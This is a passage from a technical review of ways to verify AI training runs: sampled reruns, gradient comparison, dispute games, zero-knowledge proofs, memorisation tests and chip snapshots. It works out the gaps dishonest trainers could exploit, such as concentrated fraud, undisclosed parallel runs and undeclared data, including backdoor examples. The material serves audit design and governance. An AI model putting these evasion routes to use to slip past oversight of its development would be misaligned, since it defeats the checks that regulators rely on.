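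An honest trainer with unreliable storage can fail under this rule. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being unrecoverable, the chance that all 1,000 sampled steps survive is only 37%. To pass 99% of the time, the trainer would have to reduce the loss rate to about 1 in 100,000 steps. In practice, it would need to keep several copies of its saved states and regularly test that it can recompute from them.

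Late proofs also count as failures, as does abandoning the audit after seeing the sample. Peigné and colleagues also count an unopened seed as rejection or non-compliance, but they do not say what happens if the auditor is at fault. An auditor could then block an honest trainer's approval by refusing to reveal the seed, unless the rules named a public random value as a fallback.

### Auditing in windows

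For a trainer that stores only a rolling window of weights, Peigné and colleagues set out the audit of each window as follows:

1. Before the window starts, the auditor commits to a seed for that window, or both parties agree on a future public random value.
2. When the window ends, a signed or timestamped certificate freezes its part of the chain. It also fixes the sampling rules and the deadlines.
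3. The auditor opens the seed, or the public value appears, and the formula selects steps from the window.
4. The trainer delivers every opening and proof before the deadline, and only then deletes the data.

Each window needs its own seed, because opening a shared seed after the first window would reveal the samples for all the others.

Dividing the run into windows and checking a random step in each can improve detection. Suppose the run has 1,000 windows of 100 steps. If a trainer falsifies one whole window, the auditor is certain to catch it. If the auditor instead drew 1,000 steps at random from the whole run, it would miss all 100 false steps about 37% of the time. Both methods have a 1% chance of catching a single false step.

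The timing is difficult because proving a full step would take about seven hours, while a window of 100 steps lasts less than two minutes at the one second per step assumed for the hashing estimate. The trainer would have to keep the data for each sampled step until its proof was finished, and many proofs would be in progress at once. Peigné and colleagues caution that the bound for a single audit at the end does not apply to windows. Someone would have to derive a new one that accounts for each window and the deadlines.

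### SciCheck: rerunning short segments

The proofs in that design do not yet exist for large models, but researchers have tested audits that rerun part of the training. In SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues divide a run into segments of 50 steps. At the start of each segment, the trainer saves the weights, the optimiser's state and the state of any random changes to the data. It also saves the list of batches used and the weights at the end of the segment. The trainer publishes one Merkle root per epoch.

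The verifier draws ten segments, checks their data against the roots and reruns them. It then calculates:

error = (distance between the rerun and recorded end weights) / (distance the rerun moved from the start)

For example, two steps of the one-weight model change its weight from 2 to 2.45. If the trainer recorded 2.44 as the final weight, the error is 0.01 / 0.45, or about 2%. If the trainer skipped the work and recorded 2 as both the starting and final weight, the error is 0.45 / 0.45, or 100%.

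The verifier decides how much error to accept by training its own model, rerunning segments of that training, and multiplying the largest error it finds by ten. It also uses this reference run for a first layer of checks, which look for unusual patterns in statistics such as gradient size.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on 1,620 runs of three small networks, which sorted particle-physics data, told cats from dogs, and reconstructed handwritten digits. Some trainers flipped the signs of gradients, some corrupted part of the data, and some stopped early and filled in the rest of the record. The system rejected every run with flipped gradients or corrupted data, because these attacks affected every segment.

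Trainers who stopped early did better. The table compares the share that passed the segment check with the prediction from (1 − f)¹⁰.

| Share of the run invented | Predicted to pass, at most | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The highest figure, 49%, came from the cat-and-dog network, where 22 of 45 false runs passed. In 21 of these, the sample contained no invented segments. In the other, the verifier drew the segment in which the trainer had stopped after 35 of 50 steps. The error was 58%, below the verifier's 65% tolerance for that network.

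That tolerance is very loose, reaching 84% for some runs. The network's calculations did not repeat exactly on a GPU, so even honest segments showed large errors. The full system also rejected 4.4% of honest runs of this network, but no honest runs of the other two. The statistical checks added little. The trainer had copied the statistics from its own honest steps, so the checks could not distinguish invented records from real ones.

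Rerunning ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model, mainly because of the reference run. That is too much for a frontier model, so verification at that scale would need either exact repetition or a way to set the tolerance with less compute.

Publishing a root for each epoch lets the trainer delete the segments that the verifier does not draw, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. However, the researchers did not implement the public ledger, and their software drew the segments at the start of each run. Drawing early did not affect the results because the simulated cheaters ignored the draws.

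The design also has a gap, because it does not require the segments to form one continuous run that ends in the submitted model. A trainer could record an honest run and submit a different model. The verifier could prevent this by checking that the hash at the end of each segment matches the hash at the start of the next, and that the last hash matches that of the submitted model.

### Long segments and concentrated fraud

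In the sampling formula, k is the number of draws, not the number of steps the auditor reruns. Suppose an auditor can rerun 1,000 of 100,000 steps, and the trainer has falsified one continuous stretch of 1,000. An auditor that draws 1,000 steps individually will almost always find the fraud, but one that draws 20 segments of 50 steps will miss it about 82% of the time.

Long segments let the trainer save fewer states and the auditor load fewer. They work well when fraud affects the whole run, but are a poor choice when it might be confined to a short stretch.

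### OVIG: comparing gradients

*OVIG* uses much longer segments. The provider, acting as the trainer, fine-tunes a model on the customer's published task and saves its state only at the ends of segments. After training, the provider posts Merkle roots of the saved states and the final model on a blockchain.

A committee then reruns randomly selected segments. Each member restores the saved state and repeats the training on its own GPU. The member then computes one gradient with its own final weights and another with the provider's, using the same batch for both, and compares the two gradients number by number.

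The committee sorts the differences by size and checks them against limits at 23 points, from the smallest to the largest, instead of reducing them to a single distance. The provider therefore cannot hide a large change to a few numbers behind a small average. The limits come from honest training on ten types of GPU, and in deployment the designers multiply them by three. Everyone has to trust that whoever measured the limits did so honestly.

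The researchers tested four models: the language model Qwen3-4B, the older language model BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. They generally trained only a small part of each, such as 25 million of Qwen3-4B's 4 billion weights.

The simulated providers left out a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, computed at lower precision or altered the inputs. The test rejected every altered segment and no honest ones, even when segments were 4,000 steps long. These results apply only to segments the committee reruns, so the chance of catching a dishonest provider still depends on the sample.

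A more careful attacker pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers, using examples on which the model was nearly undecided. Without a check, the attack changed 86% of the chosen answers in Qwen3-4B and all of them in ResNet-152 and BERT-large. When the attacker had to stay within the gradient limits, it changed none. Checking a single distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, gave much weaker protection. With segments of 2,000 steps, the attacker still changed every chosen answer in Qwen3-4B.

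This partly answers the worry that a trainer could exploit a tolerance by making many tiny changes. But the attack on Qwen3-4B lasted only 100 steps, and at the median it moved the model about 0.0014% of the way to the wrong answer. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of steps, a million steps would move it about 14% of the way, so a long attack might still succeed on the closest cases. The researchers did not test this.

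False rejections could also add up. They were rare in most tests, but the test rejected up to 1.1% of honest segments when it used limits measured on a different dataset. At that rate, an honest provider would fail an audit of 25 segments about 24% of the time, because a single rejection fails the audit.

The reported overhead was 14.3% for a run of a million steps, divided into segments of 2,000 steps, with a committee of five checking 5% of the segments. The accounting is unclear, because five members who each repeated 5% of the steps would together repeat 25% of the run. With segments of one step, training and checking together took more than 16 times the resources of training alone, because the committee spent most of its time loading and checking saved states. Longer segments also cut the provider's storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB.

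With 5% of segments checked, a provider that alters only one segment has a 95% chance of escaping detection. To deter cheating, the designers rely on a deposit that the provider loses if it fails the audit. They calculate that about $493 would be enough in their example, where the provider has little to gain. By the same formula, a hidden backdoor that affected one segment and was worth $1 million to the provider would require a deposit of about $21 million. A deposit is even less likely to deter a government that wants to hide a military project.

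### Finding the first step on which two parties disagree

Sampling doesn't determine who is right when a trainer and an auditor rerun the same work and get different results. A court or an international body would have to decide, perhaps with very little computing power of its own. A dispute game makes this possible by narrowing the disagreement to one small calculation.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes such a game for a customer who gives the same training task to two or more companies. The customer accepts the results if they match. If they differ, a referee compares the companies' records. The companies started from the same weights and ended with different ones, so there must be a first step at which they diverged.

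The simplest method is the search by halves that Srivastava and colleagues use on their trees of checkpoints. In a run of 100,000 steps, the range that contains the first difference shrinks like this:

100,000 → 50,000 → 25,000 → 12,500 → 6,250 → 3,125 → 1,563 → 782 → 391 → 196 → 98 → 49 → 25 → 13 → 7 → 4 → 2 → 1

This takes 17 rounds. The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, rounded up, so a run ten times as long needs only three or four more rounds.

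Arun and colleagues use fewer rounds with more hashes in each. The parties save checkpoints at regular intervals during training. Once the referee has found the interval that contains the first difference, they rerun that interval and save checkpoints closer together. For 100,000 steps, this works out as follows:

| Parts per round | Rounds | Steps each party repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | Up to about 100,000 |
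| 20 | 4 | About 5,300 |
| 100 | 3 | About 1,010 |

The first row assumes that the parties save only one state in the middle of each range. They could avoid the reruns by saving the state after every step, but this would take far more storage. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with 4.05 TB per full state, 20 checkpoints would take 81 TB and 100 would take 405 TB.

### From one step to one operation

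A single step of a large model may still be too much for the referee, so Verde has a second phase. Each party lists every operation in the disputed step, in an agreed order, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The root of a Merkle tree over this list must match the hash that the party gave for the step in the first phase, so neither can change its story. The referee then finds the first operation on which the lists differ. There are three possibilities:

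- **The operations themselves differ.** The referee looks up which one the customer's model requires.
- **The inputs differ.** The referee traces the input back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation. The parties have already agreed on both, so only one of them can be telling the truth.
- **The outputs differ.** The referee recomputes the operation from the agreed inputs.

In the one-weight model, suppose both parties start with a weight of 2 and agree on the predictions, 2 and 4. The first party then reports a gradient of −3 and a new weight of 2.3, and the second reports a gradient of −4 and a new weight of 2.4. They first differ on the gradient, so the referee recomputes it, gets −3 and rejects the second party's result without needing to check the new weights.

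Arun and colleagues estimate that recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. If even that is too much, the referee can divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces and continue the search.

### What the dispute game requires

The game works only if honest parties get identical results. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order, so it does not need the rounding logs used by Srivastava and colleagues. With RepOps, training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on an older T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model took 126% longer. The library works only with 32-bit numbers and on one GPU at a time, so it could not support a frontier run. The published measurements cover the library and the overhead of hashing, but not a complete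 dispute.

At least one party must also be honest. If two companies submit different false results, the referee will expose one and accept the other, and if they submit the same false result, there is no dispute for the referee to resolve.

The largest cost is the second training run. A customer who fine-tunes a small model might pay for the work twice, but a regulator could not repeat every $100 million run. The second phase of the game would still be useful in an audit based on sampling. If the auditor reran one sampled step and got a different result, the auditor and the trainer could find the first operation on which they disagreed, and a judge could recompute it without trusting either side. The judge would need to see the inputs to that operation, which a trainer with a secret architecture may not want to reveal.

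## Checking a step without seeing it: zero-knowledge proofs

A trainer that wants to keep its numbers private can prove that a step is correct without showing it to an auditor or a judge. Researchers have built proofs of training for several years, but most cover every operation in a step, which takes too much computation for a frontier run. Peigné and colleagues want to prove only a random sample of the operations, in the same arithmetic that the trainer's GPUs use. This should take far less computation, but they have not built it yet, and their main estimate of the computation needed assumes an unrealistically small batch.

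### Proving every operation

To prove a calculation, the trainer first translates it into equations called constraints. These equations use a finite field, a system of whole numbers that wrap around at a prime, so the trainer stores fractions in fixed point, with a set number of decimal places. With two places, 1.25 becomes 125 and 2.30 becomes 230. Their product, 28,750, represents 2.8750, so the trainer divides it by 100 and rounds to return to two places.

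If the prime were 101, 60 + 60 would wrap around to 19, and a large number would look like a small one. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, warn that a dishonest trainer could cause such overflows on purpose to make a false model look valid. Their system therefore also proves that the numbers stay within a permitted range.

These proofs are slow mainly because the trainer has to account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, which fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the software works through one layer at a time. One shortcut for the auditor is a method called sumcheck, which can test a claim about a sum of a billion terms in about 30 short rounds of questions, but the trainer still has to process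 all billion terms to answer them.

### From simple models to language models

According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the early practical proofs of training, such as one that Garg and others published in 2023, covered little more than logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input. Later systems handled neural networks. One, zkDL, covers image networks with tens of millions of weights. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), lets the trainer keep adding steps without fixing their number in advance. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) extended the approach to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time.

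For large language models, researchers have applied zero-knowledge proofs to only a limited kind of training. VeriLoRA covers fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a finished model. Only these matrices change during the fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes another system for adapter fine-tuning.

| System | What the trainer proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
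|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One adapter step | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One adapter step on 2,048 tokens | Size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The loss of a finished model on 512 tokens | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

Xia and colleagues caution that such figures come from different hardware, settings and security levels, so they are not directly comparable.

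Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a laptop checks the proof of one step in about 8 milliseconds and a combined proof of 10,000 steps in 132 milliseconds. Producing the proof of one step takes 17 seconds, so producing all 10,000 one after another would take the trainer about 47 hours.

The last system in the table checks only the finished model. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts it. The work needed for the proof therefore does not depend on how long the training took. But the proof doesn't show how the trainer produced the model, so a model trained on forbidden data could pass. The 131 seconds cover only the main operations.

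A VeriLoRA proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. For full training, Peigné and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Baker and colleagues of about 500,000 times. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. At VeriLoRA's rate it would cost $100 billion, but that rate is for adapter steps, which do not include computing the gradients for the original weights.

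Another problem is that the proof uses finite-field arithmetic, which is exact, whereas GPUs round after each addition, so the order of addition affects their results. The proof therefore describes a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed. This may not matter much for a single answer from a finished model, but the two calculations would diverge over a long training run.

Melissaris and colleagues avoid the mismatch by also doing the training in fixed point. Accuracy stayed within 1% of the ordinary version, but they trained their models with XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees from tables of data. To do the same, frontier developers would have to give up the 16-bit floating-point arithmetic that their GPUs are built to do quickly.

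### Rerunning the step and checking the answer

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. To prove that 13 is the square root of 169, a trainer only has to prove that 13 × 13 = 169. Melissaris and colleagues use this idea for decision trees. They check that each split in the finished trees was the best one available, instead of growing the trees again inside the proof.

Peigné and colleagues apply the same idea to a training step:

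1. The auditor picks a step from the record, along with the operations and entries to check.
2. The trainer loads the weights for that step and runs it again on its GPUs, outside the proof.
3. The trainer gives the resulting numbers to a program running in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM). These numbers are called hints, and the program does not trust them yet.
4. The program confirms that each hint it uses opens against a root the trainer published during the run.
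5. The program recomputes the chosen entries from their inputs, rounding as the GPU did.
6. The zkVM produces a proof of about 200 KB, which the auditor can check in milliseconds.

The rerun does not make the proof larger, because the zkVM only has to prove steps 4 and 5. The program is public and works for any model whose operations it supports. It reads the training specification as a private input and checks that the specification's hash matches the one the trainer published before the run.

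The proof system still works with whole numbers, so the program splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and significant digits. BF16, the 16-bit format that many trainers use, keeps eight significant binary digits. In this format, 1.5 is 192/128 and 1.25 is 160/128. To multiply them, the program multiplies 192 by 160 to get 30,720. Dividing that by 128² gives 1.875, the correct product.

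The program then has to add this product to a running total in FP32, a 32-bit format, and round the result. Peigné and colleagues estimate that one multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints. They assume the chip adds one product at a time, which an A100 does not do, so the true number may differ. Activation functions take fewer constraints, about 15 each, because BF16 has only 65,536 possible values and the program can look up the right answer in a table.

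### Why Freivalds' shortcut fails

Most of the computation in a step is matrix multiplication. In exact arithmetic, Freivalds' algorithm can check a matrix product with little computation. To test whether C = A · B, the auditor picks a random list of numbers, r, and compares A · (B · r) with C · r.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If r is (1, 3), then B · r is (23, 31), and A · (B · r) is (85, 193). C · r is also (85, 193). If the trainer changed the 50 to 51, C · r would be (85, 196), and the auditor would notice.

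For two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, this reduces the work from 4.4 trillion multiplications to about 0.8 billion, and it would catch a single false entry almost every time.

Rounding breaks the method because it can make an honest trainer fail the test. The earlier chip keeps three significant digits, so it gets 1,000 when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right. Let A be the row (1000, 4, 4) and B a column of three 1s, so that C is 1,000. If r is 2, then C · r is 2,000. But B · r is a column of 2s, so to compute A · (B · r) the chip adds 2,000, 8 and 8, which rounds to 2,010 and then to 2,020.

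The trainer could convert every number to a very large whole number and use exact arithmetic. Peigné and colleagues estimate that each operation would then take about 121 times as much computation, and the trainer would still have to prove separately that the GPU had rounded correctly. Recent theoretical work on sumcheck allows small errors, which might make a similar shortcut possible and reduce the computation needed for the proof by a factor of 10 to 100. However, it is difficult to set an error limit that accepts honest rounding but rejects deliberate changes. Training in 8-bit whole numbers would also solve the problem, because their sums do not need rounding, but no frontier developer is known to pre-train entirely this way.

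### Checking 4,605 entries

Without a shortcut, the program checks a random sample of entries in each matrix product. It recomputes each one in full, multiplying a row of the first matrix by a column of the second. The calculation is the same as for sampling steps. If 1% of the entries are false, the chance that 4,605 random ones are all correct is:

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

The number of checks does not depend on the size of the matrix. To calculate the queries for 2,048 tokens in one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, a GPU produces about 34 million entries, and checking 4,605 of them is enough for this guarantee.

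However, 1% of that matrix is 336,000 entries, and a trainer may not need to change that many. If it altered every entry for one token out of 2,048, the sample would miss all of them about 11% of the time. If it altered one entry in 10,000, the chance of missing them all would be 63%. Other checks might not catch the changes either, because later calculations can be done correctly on the false values. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved how well the whole design protects against changes below 1%.

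The program also has to tie each row and column to a published root. The estimate includes six openings per sampled entry, which is enough only if one opening can cover a whole row or column. But the forward pass uses the rows of a layer's input matrix, one for each token, while the weight gradient uses its columns. The trainer would have to build two Merkle trees for that matrix, or the program would have to hash all of it inside the proof.

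According to the paper, sampling reduces the work for a full step by a factor of about 82,000. But multiplying out the model's dimensions gives about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ constraints for checking every entry for 2,048 tokens, not the published 5.5 × 10¹⁸, so the reduction is a factor of about 8,500.

### An example with two machines

Peigné and colleagues explain the full procedure using a two-layer network. Each layer runs on its own machine, and a network tap observes the link between the machines. They give no numbers, so the ones here are made up and ignore rounding.

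Each layer multiplies its input by its weights and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer has two outputs, with weights (3, −1) and (1, −2). The second layer has one output, with weights (2, 5). The input is (1, 2), the correct answer is 3, and the learning rate is 0.05. The loss is half the squared error, so its gradient is the prediction minus the correct answer.

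After publishing its commitment, the trainer carries out the step:

| Where | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 and 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 | 1, −3 |
| Machine 1 | ReLU | 1, 0 |
| Message to machine 2 | | 1, 0 |
| Machine 2 | 2 × 1 + 5 × 0, then ReLU | 2 |
| Machine 2 | Prediction minus correct answer | −1 |
| Machine 2 | Gradient for its weights: −1 × (1, 0) | −1, 0 |
| Message to machine 1 | −1 × (2, 5) | −2, −5 |
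| Machine 1 | Gradient for its first pair of weights: −2 × (1, 2) | −2, −4 |
| Both | New weights | (3.1, −0.8), (1, −2), (2.05, 5) |

The second pair of weights on machine 1 does not change because ReLU set that output to zero. The trainer publishes Merkle roots for the inputs and outputs of both layers, the values after ReLU, the gradients and the new weights. The tap records a hash of each message.

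Now suppose the auditor asks about the first output on machine 1, which the trainer recorded as 1. The program in the zkVM makes six checks:

1. The private specification has the hash that the trainer committed to.
2. The input, (1, 2), opens against the root for the first layer's input.
3. The weights, (3, −1), open against the root for the weights at this step.
4. Multiplying them gives 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1, and this value opens against the root for the layer's output.
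5. The ReLU table gives 1 for an input of 1, and this value opens against the root for the values after ReLU.
6. The same 1 appears at the right place in the message that the tap hashed.

If all six succeed, the zkVM produces a proof that lists the roots it used. The auditor verifies the proof and confirms that these roots match the trainer's published record and the tap's record. The auditor never sees the input, the weights or the output.

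The program has to check both the openings and the arithmetic. If the trainer had recorded an output of 2, the fourth check would fail. The trainer could make the arithmetic work by claiming that the first weight was 4, since 4 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 2, but then the third check would fail.

These six checks tie the input to the root for the layer's input but not to the dataset, so a trainer that used undeclared data could pass them. The program would also need to open the input against the dataset root.

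The example also stops at the first message, so it doesn't check the backward pass. To check it, the program could multiply the −2 from the second message by the input 2 to get a gradient of −4, and compare this with the published gradient. It could then check that the new weight is −1 − 0.05 × (−4) = −0.8.

### The published cost estimates

For Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné and colleagues estimate that one layer requires about 2.1 × 10¹¹ constraints, including the backward pass, and all 126 layers require 2.6 × 10¹³. They assume that a GPU can prove a million constraints per second and costs $2 an hour. On these assumptions, the genesis proof, which also covers one full step, would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000, as quoted earlier. With 16,384 GPUs, it would take 25 minutes and cost the same.

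They suggest the following mix of checks for a run of 100,000 steps:

| What the trainer proves | Cost of one | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row, forward or backward | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full step | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |
| All checks | | | $326,000 |

The total is about 0.33% of the cost of a $100 million run.

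The two main assumptions are uncertain. A multiplication and addition could take 50 to 150 constraints, so a full step could cost between about $8,000 and $23,000. Peigné and colleagues also say that the assumed proving speed may be too optimistic.

### What the cheap mix would find

Ten full-step checks have only about a 10% chance of finding fraud that affects 1% of steps. The 1,000 thorough checks in the security calculation would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the cost of the run, on top of the 2 to 10% for determinism, hashing and storage. The paper estimates $7 million to $14 million for 500 to 1,000 random checks in the worst case, but its cost summary uses the $326,000 figure.

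The 10,000 single-operation checks would easily catch a trainer that filled 1% of its steps with random numbers, because about 100 of the checks would fall on those steps. They would be much less likely to catch a trainer that falsified one operation in each of those steps. A step has 2,646 multiplications that involve weight matrices, three for each of the seven matrices in each layer. If one of these is false in 1% of steps, 10,000 random checks have about a 4% chance of finding a false one. This is a best case for the auditor, because it assumes that checking a false operation always exposes it.

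*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness in testing whether a company answered a query with the right model. Differences between the right model and a substitute usually appeared only in the later layers, so a check at a random place would often miss the substitute. The researchers solved this by choosing a random output and following a random path back to the input, checking every value on the way. Their method takes milliseconds, but it reveals some of the model's numbers and was designed for finished models. The six-layer checks in the proposed mix follow the calculation in a similar way, but each covers less than 5% of the model's layers.

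The cheaper mix therefore provides less assurance than the earlier proofs. Baker and colleagues estimated the cost of proving a whole training run, while Peigné and colleagues would prove only some entries in some steps. Their mix may be enough for narrower questions. For example, they estimate that checking whether a trainer stayed within a declared limit on computing would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

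### The cost of a realistic batch

The estimate for a full step also assumes that the batch contains only 2,048 tokens. Batch size makes little difference to the forward pass, where the work for one sampled entry depends on the width of the layer. But each entry in a weight gradient is a sum over every token in the batch. Recomputing one entry takes about 184,000 constraints with 2,048 tokens and 377 million with about 4.2 million tokens.

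Peigné and colleagues do not calculate the cost for a batch of this size, but it follows from their other assumptions:

| | 2,048 tokens | 4.2 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints for a full step | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Time on 1,024 GPUs | 7 hours | 18 days |
| Cost of one full step | $14,000 | $870,000 |
| Cost of ten full steps | $140,000 | $8.7 million |
| Cost of 1,000 full steps | $14 million | $870 million |

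A training step costs about $1,000 to run, and proving the full step would then cost about 870 times as much. That is close to VeriLoRA's ratio, although the two systems prove different things. Ten full-step proofs would cost almost 9% of the $100 million run, and 1,000 would cost almost nine times as much as the run. Checking one weight gradient would cost almost $1,000 instead of $12.

Most of this increase may be avoidable. Large clusters already split a batch into slices, calculate a gradient for each slice, and add the results. After the auditor chose a step, the trainer could publish a root for each slice's gradient before learning which entries the auditor would check. For each sampled entry, the program would add up the values from all 2,048 slices and recompute one of them, chosen at random. By the same cost model, a full step would then cost about $22,000. However, the trainer would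 have to hash the gradients from all the slices, which would come to about 1.7 petabytes per step. The paper does not describe such a method.

The estimate also assumes fewer checks of attention than of other operations. Attention software never stores its scores, so the program has to recompute them for each sampled entry. To limit the cost, Peigné and colleagues check only 500 attention outputs per layer. If 1% of the outputs were false, the sample would miss them about once in 150 cases, compared with once in 10²⁰ for an ordinary matrix product. They rely on the published roots on either side of the operation to make up for the smaller sample, but a trainer can compute a root from false values as easily as from true ones. Matching the odds for a matrix product would take 4,605 outputs per layer, which would raise the cost of a full step from $14,000 to about $43,000 for sequences of 2,048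 tokens. Longer sequences would cost more, because each sampled token has more earlier tokens to attend to.

### What nobody has demonstrated

Nobody has produced a proof for the backward pass of a whole language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge this and call producing such a proof the riskiest part of their plan. Their first goal is a working proof for a transformer with at least a million weights, in which every bit of the gradient matches the GPU's result. If this is impossible, they would have to redesign the method.

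zkDL proved a backward pass in fixed-point arithmetic for models with more than a million weights, so their claim in one passage that nobody has done this for a model with a million weights is too broad. Nobody has yet tested floating-point rounding, a full backward pass and a zkVM together. Nor has anyone measured how many constraints a multiplication and addition actually takes, or how quickly a GPU could prove them.

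A first test could run on one GPU. If each layer in the paper's two-layer example had 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, the network would have about 2.1 million weights. With 100 sampled entries per tensor, the forward pass would take about 25 million constraints, or 25 seconds at the assumed speed. Adding the backward pass would roughly double or triple both figures.

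## Evidence that the recorded computation took place

The trainer chooses the numbers in every commitment described in the previous sections. The auditor can check that these numbers agree with each other. However, Peigné and colleagues point out that, without an independent witness, a trainer could publish a consistent record of a computation that its cluster never performed.

To invent a record that survives a thorough audit, the trainer would have to compute almost every step correctly somewhere. It would be easier to record one real run and leave out another. A developer with 20,000 chips could train a modest model on 2,000 of them, record every step accurately, and use the other 18,000 for a run it never mentions. If it released a different model from the one in the record, the auditor could notice by comparing hashes, as described for SciCheck, but the auditor could not learn of a second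 run from an accurate record of the first.

Researchers have also shown that forged records could pass the checks in early Proof-of-Learning schemes, as Choi and colleagues recount. An auditor therefore needs evidence beyond the trainer's own account. That evidence could come from the model's weights, the chips, or the network connecting the chips.

### Traces of the training data in the weights

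The test that Choi and colleagues developed uses a side effect of training. For a while after a model trains on a piece of text, it predicts that text better than similar text it has never processed. They measure this as:

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the example

Suppose the average loss on held-out text is 3.20 at one checkpoint and 3.18 at the next, while the loss on one passage falls from 3.21 to 3.05. The passage's memorisation rises from −0.01 to 0.13, which suggests that the trainer used it between the two checkpoints. If the trainer had only claimed to use the passage, its memorisation would probably have stayed near zero.

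The auditor repeats this for a sample of examples from each segment of the run, using several checkpoints before and after the segment. In an honest run, average memorisation peaks at the first checkpoint after the segment and then fades. A missing peak suggests that the checkpoint did not come from training on the declared data.

Choi and colleagues trained the 124-million-weight GPT-2 and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia's developer, EleutherAI, released the exact order of the training data. The peak appeared in both families and was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for frontier runs. It was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

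The same measurements can reveal skipped data. The auditor finds the level of improvement that 10% of held-out examples fall below, then counts how many of the declared training examples also fall below it. Suppose this is normally 1% for examples the trainer really used. If the trainer skipped half of a segment, the share would be:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

Dividing by 10% gives 55%, an upper limit on the share of skipped examples. In the GPT-2 experiments, this limit distinguished honest segments from those in which the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the data. But a high limit does not prove that the trainer skipped anything, so the auditor has to rerun the segment to be sure.

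### What the memorisation test costs and misses

The new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the training run. For each segment, the auditor calculates the loss on four samples, each 1% of the segment's size, and calculating a loss takes about a third of the computation of training on the same text. For a $100 million run, the tests would cost about $1.3 million. This doesn't include rerunning suspicious segments. In the GPT-2 experiment, each segment was one eighteenth of the run, so rerunning one would add 5.6% of the run's computation.

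The tests assume that the data fixes the order of training. Choi and colleagues have the trainer hash every example, join the hashes to a 32-bit number of its choice, and hash the result to get the seed for both the data order and the starting weights. Changing one letter in the dataset produces a different order, so the trainer cannot easily find a second dataset that explains the same checkpoints. The trainer has less freedom than it does with the master seed in the 2026 design, but it can still choose from about 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers.

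The largest gap is undeclared data, because the auditor cannot measure memorisation of text it doesn't know about. A large addition may still show up because it moves the weights further than expected. In the experiments, adding 50% more text of the same kind to a segment produced a visible jump, as did adding 5% computer code. Smaller additions can go unnoticed, so the method cannot yet detect a few copyrighted books or the examples needed to plant a backdoor. In Liu and Sharma's later comparison, the test also could not reliably detect added data.

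Small direct edits to the weights can also escape detection. Choi and colleagues left the problem of detecting false claims about settings such as the learning rate to later work. The full method does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist in advance. It also requires the auditor to calculate losses with the trainer's model and data, which conflicts with the aim of keeping both private.

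Even so, a trainer would find it hard to produce a series of checkpoints that all show the right traces of the right data without doing the training.

### Weight snapshots taken by the chips

The memorisation test works only if the trainer hands over its checkpoints, so it cannot reveal a run the trainer has kept secret. Shavit proposed a three-step plan in which the chips themselves keep a record.

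**Logging on the chip.** At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the computation and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory to the trainer's storage. It hashes this copy and either stores the hash where only the firmware can write or signs it and sends it to a server the auditor trusts. The timing must be random because a trainer that knew when the next copy was due could load harmless weights just before it.

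For each snapshot, the trainer has to provide a training transcript that leads to those weights. Even the fraction of a large model held on one chip contains millions or billions of numbers, so a trainer would have almost no chance of matching them by accident. Shavit also wants every run to start from weights produced by a public random generator, so that a trainer cannot report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended.

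An international register would list the owner of every advanced AI chip. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of the required kind, so governments could count the chips at those factories. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of each owner's chips, checking the serial numbers and logs and looking for signs of tampering.

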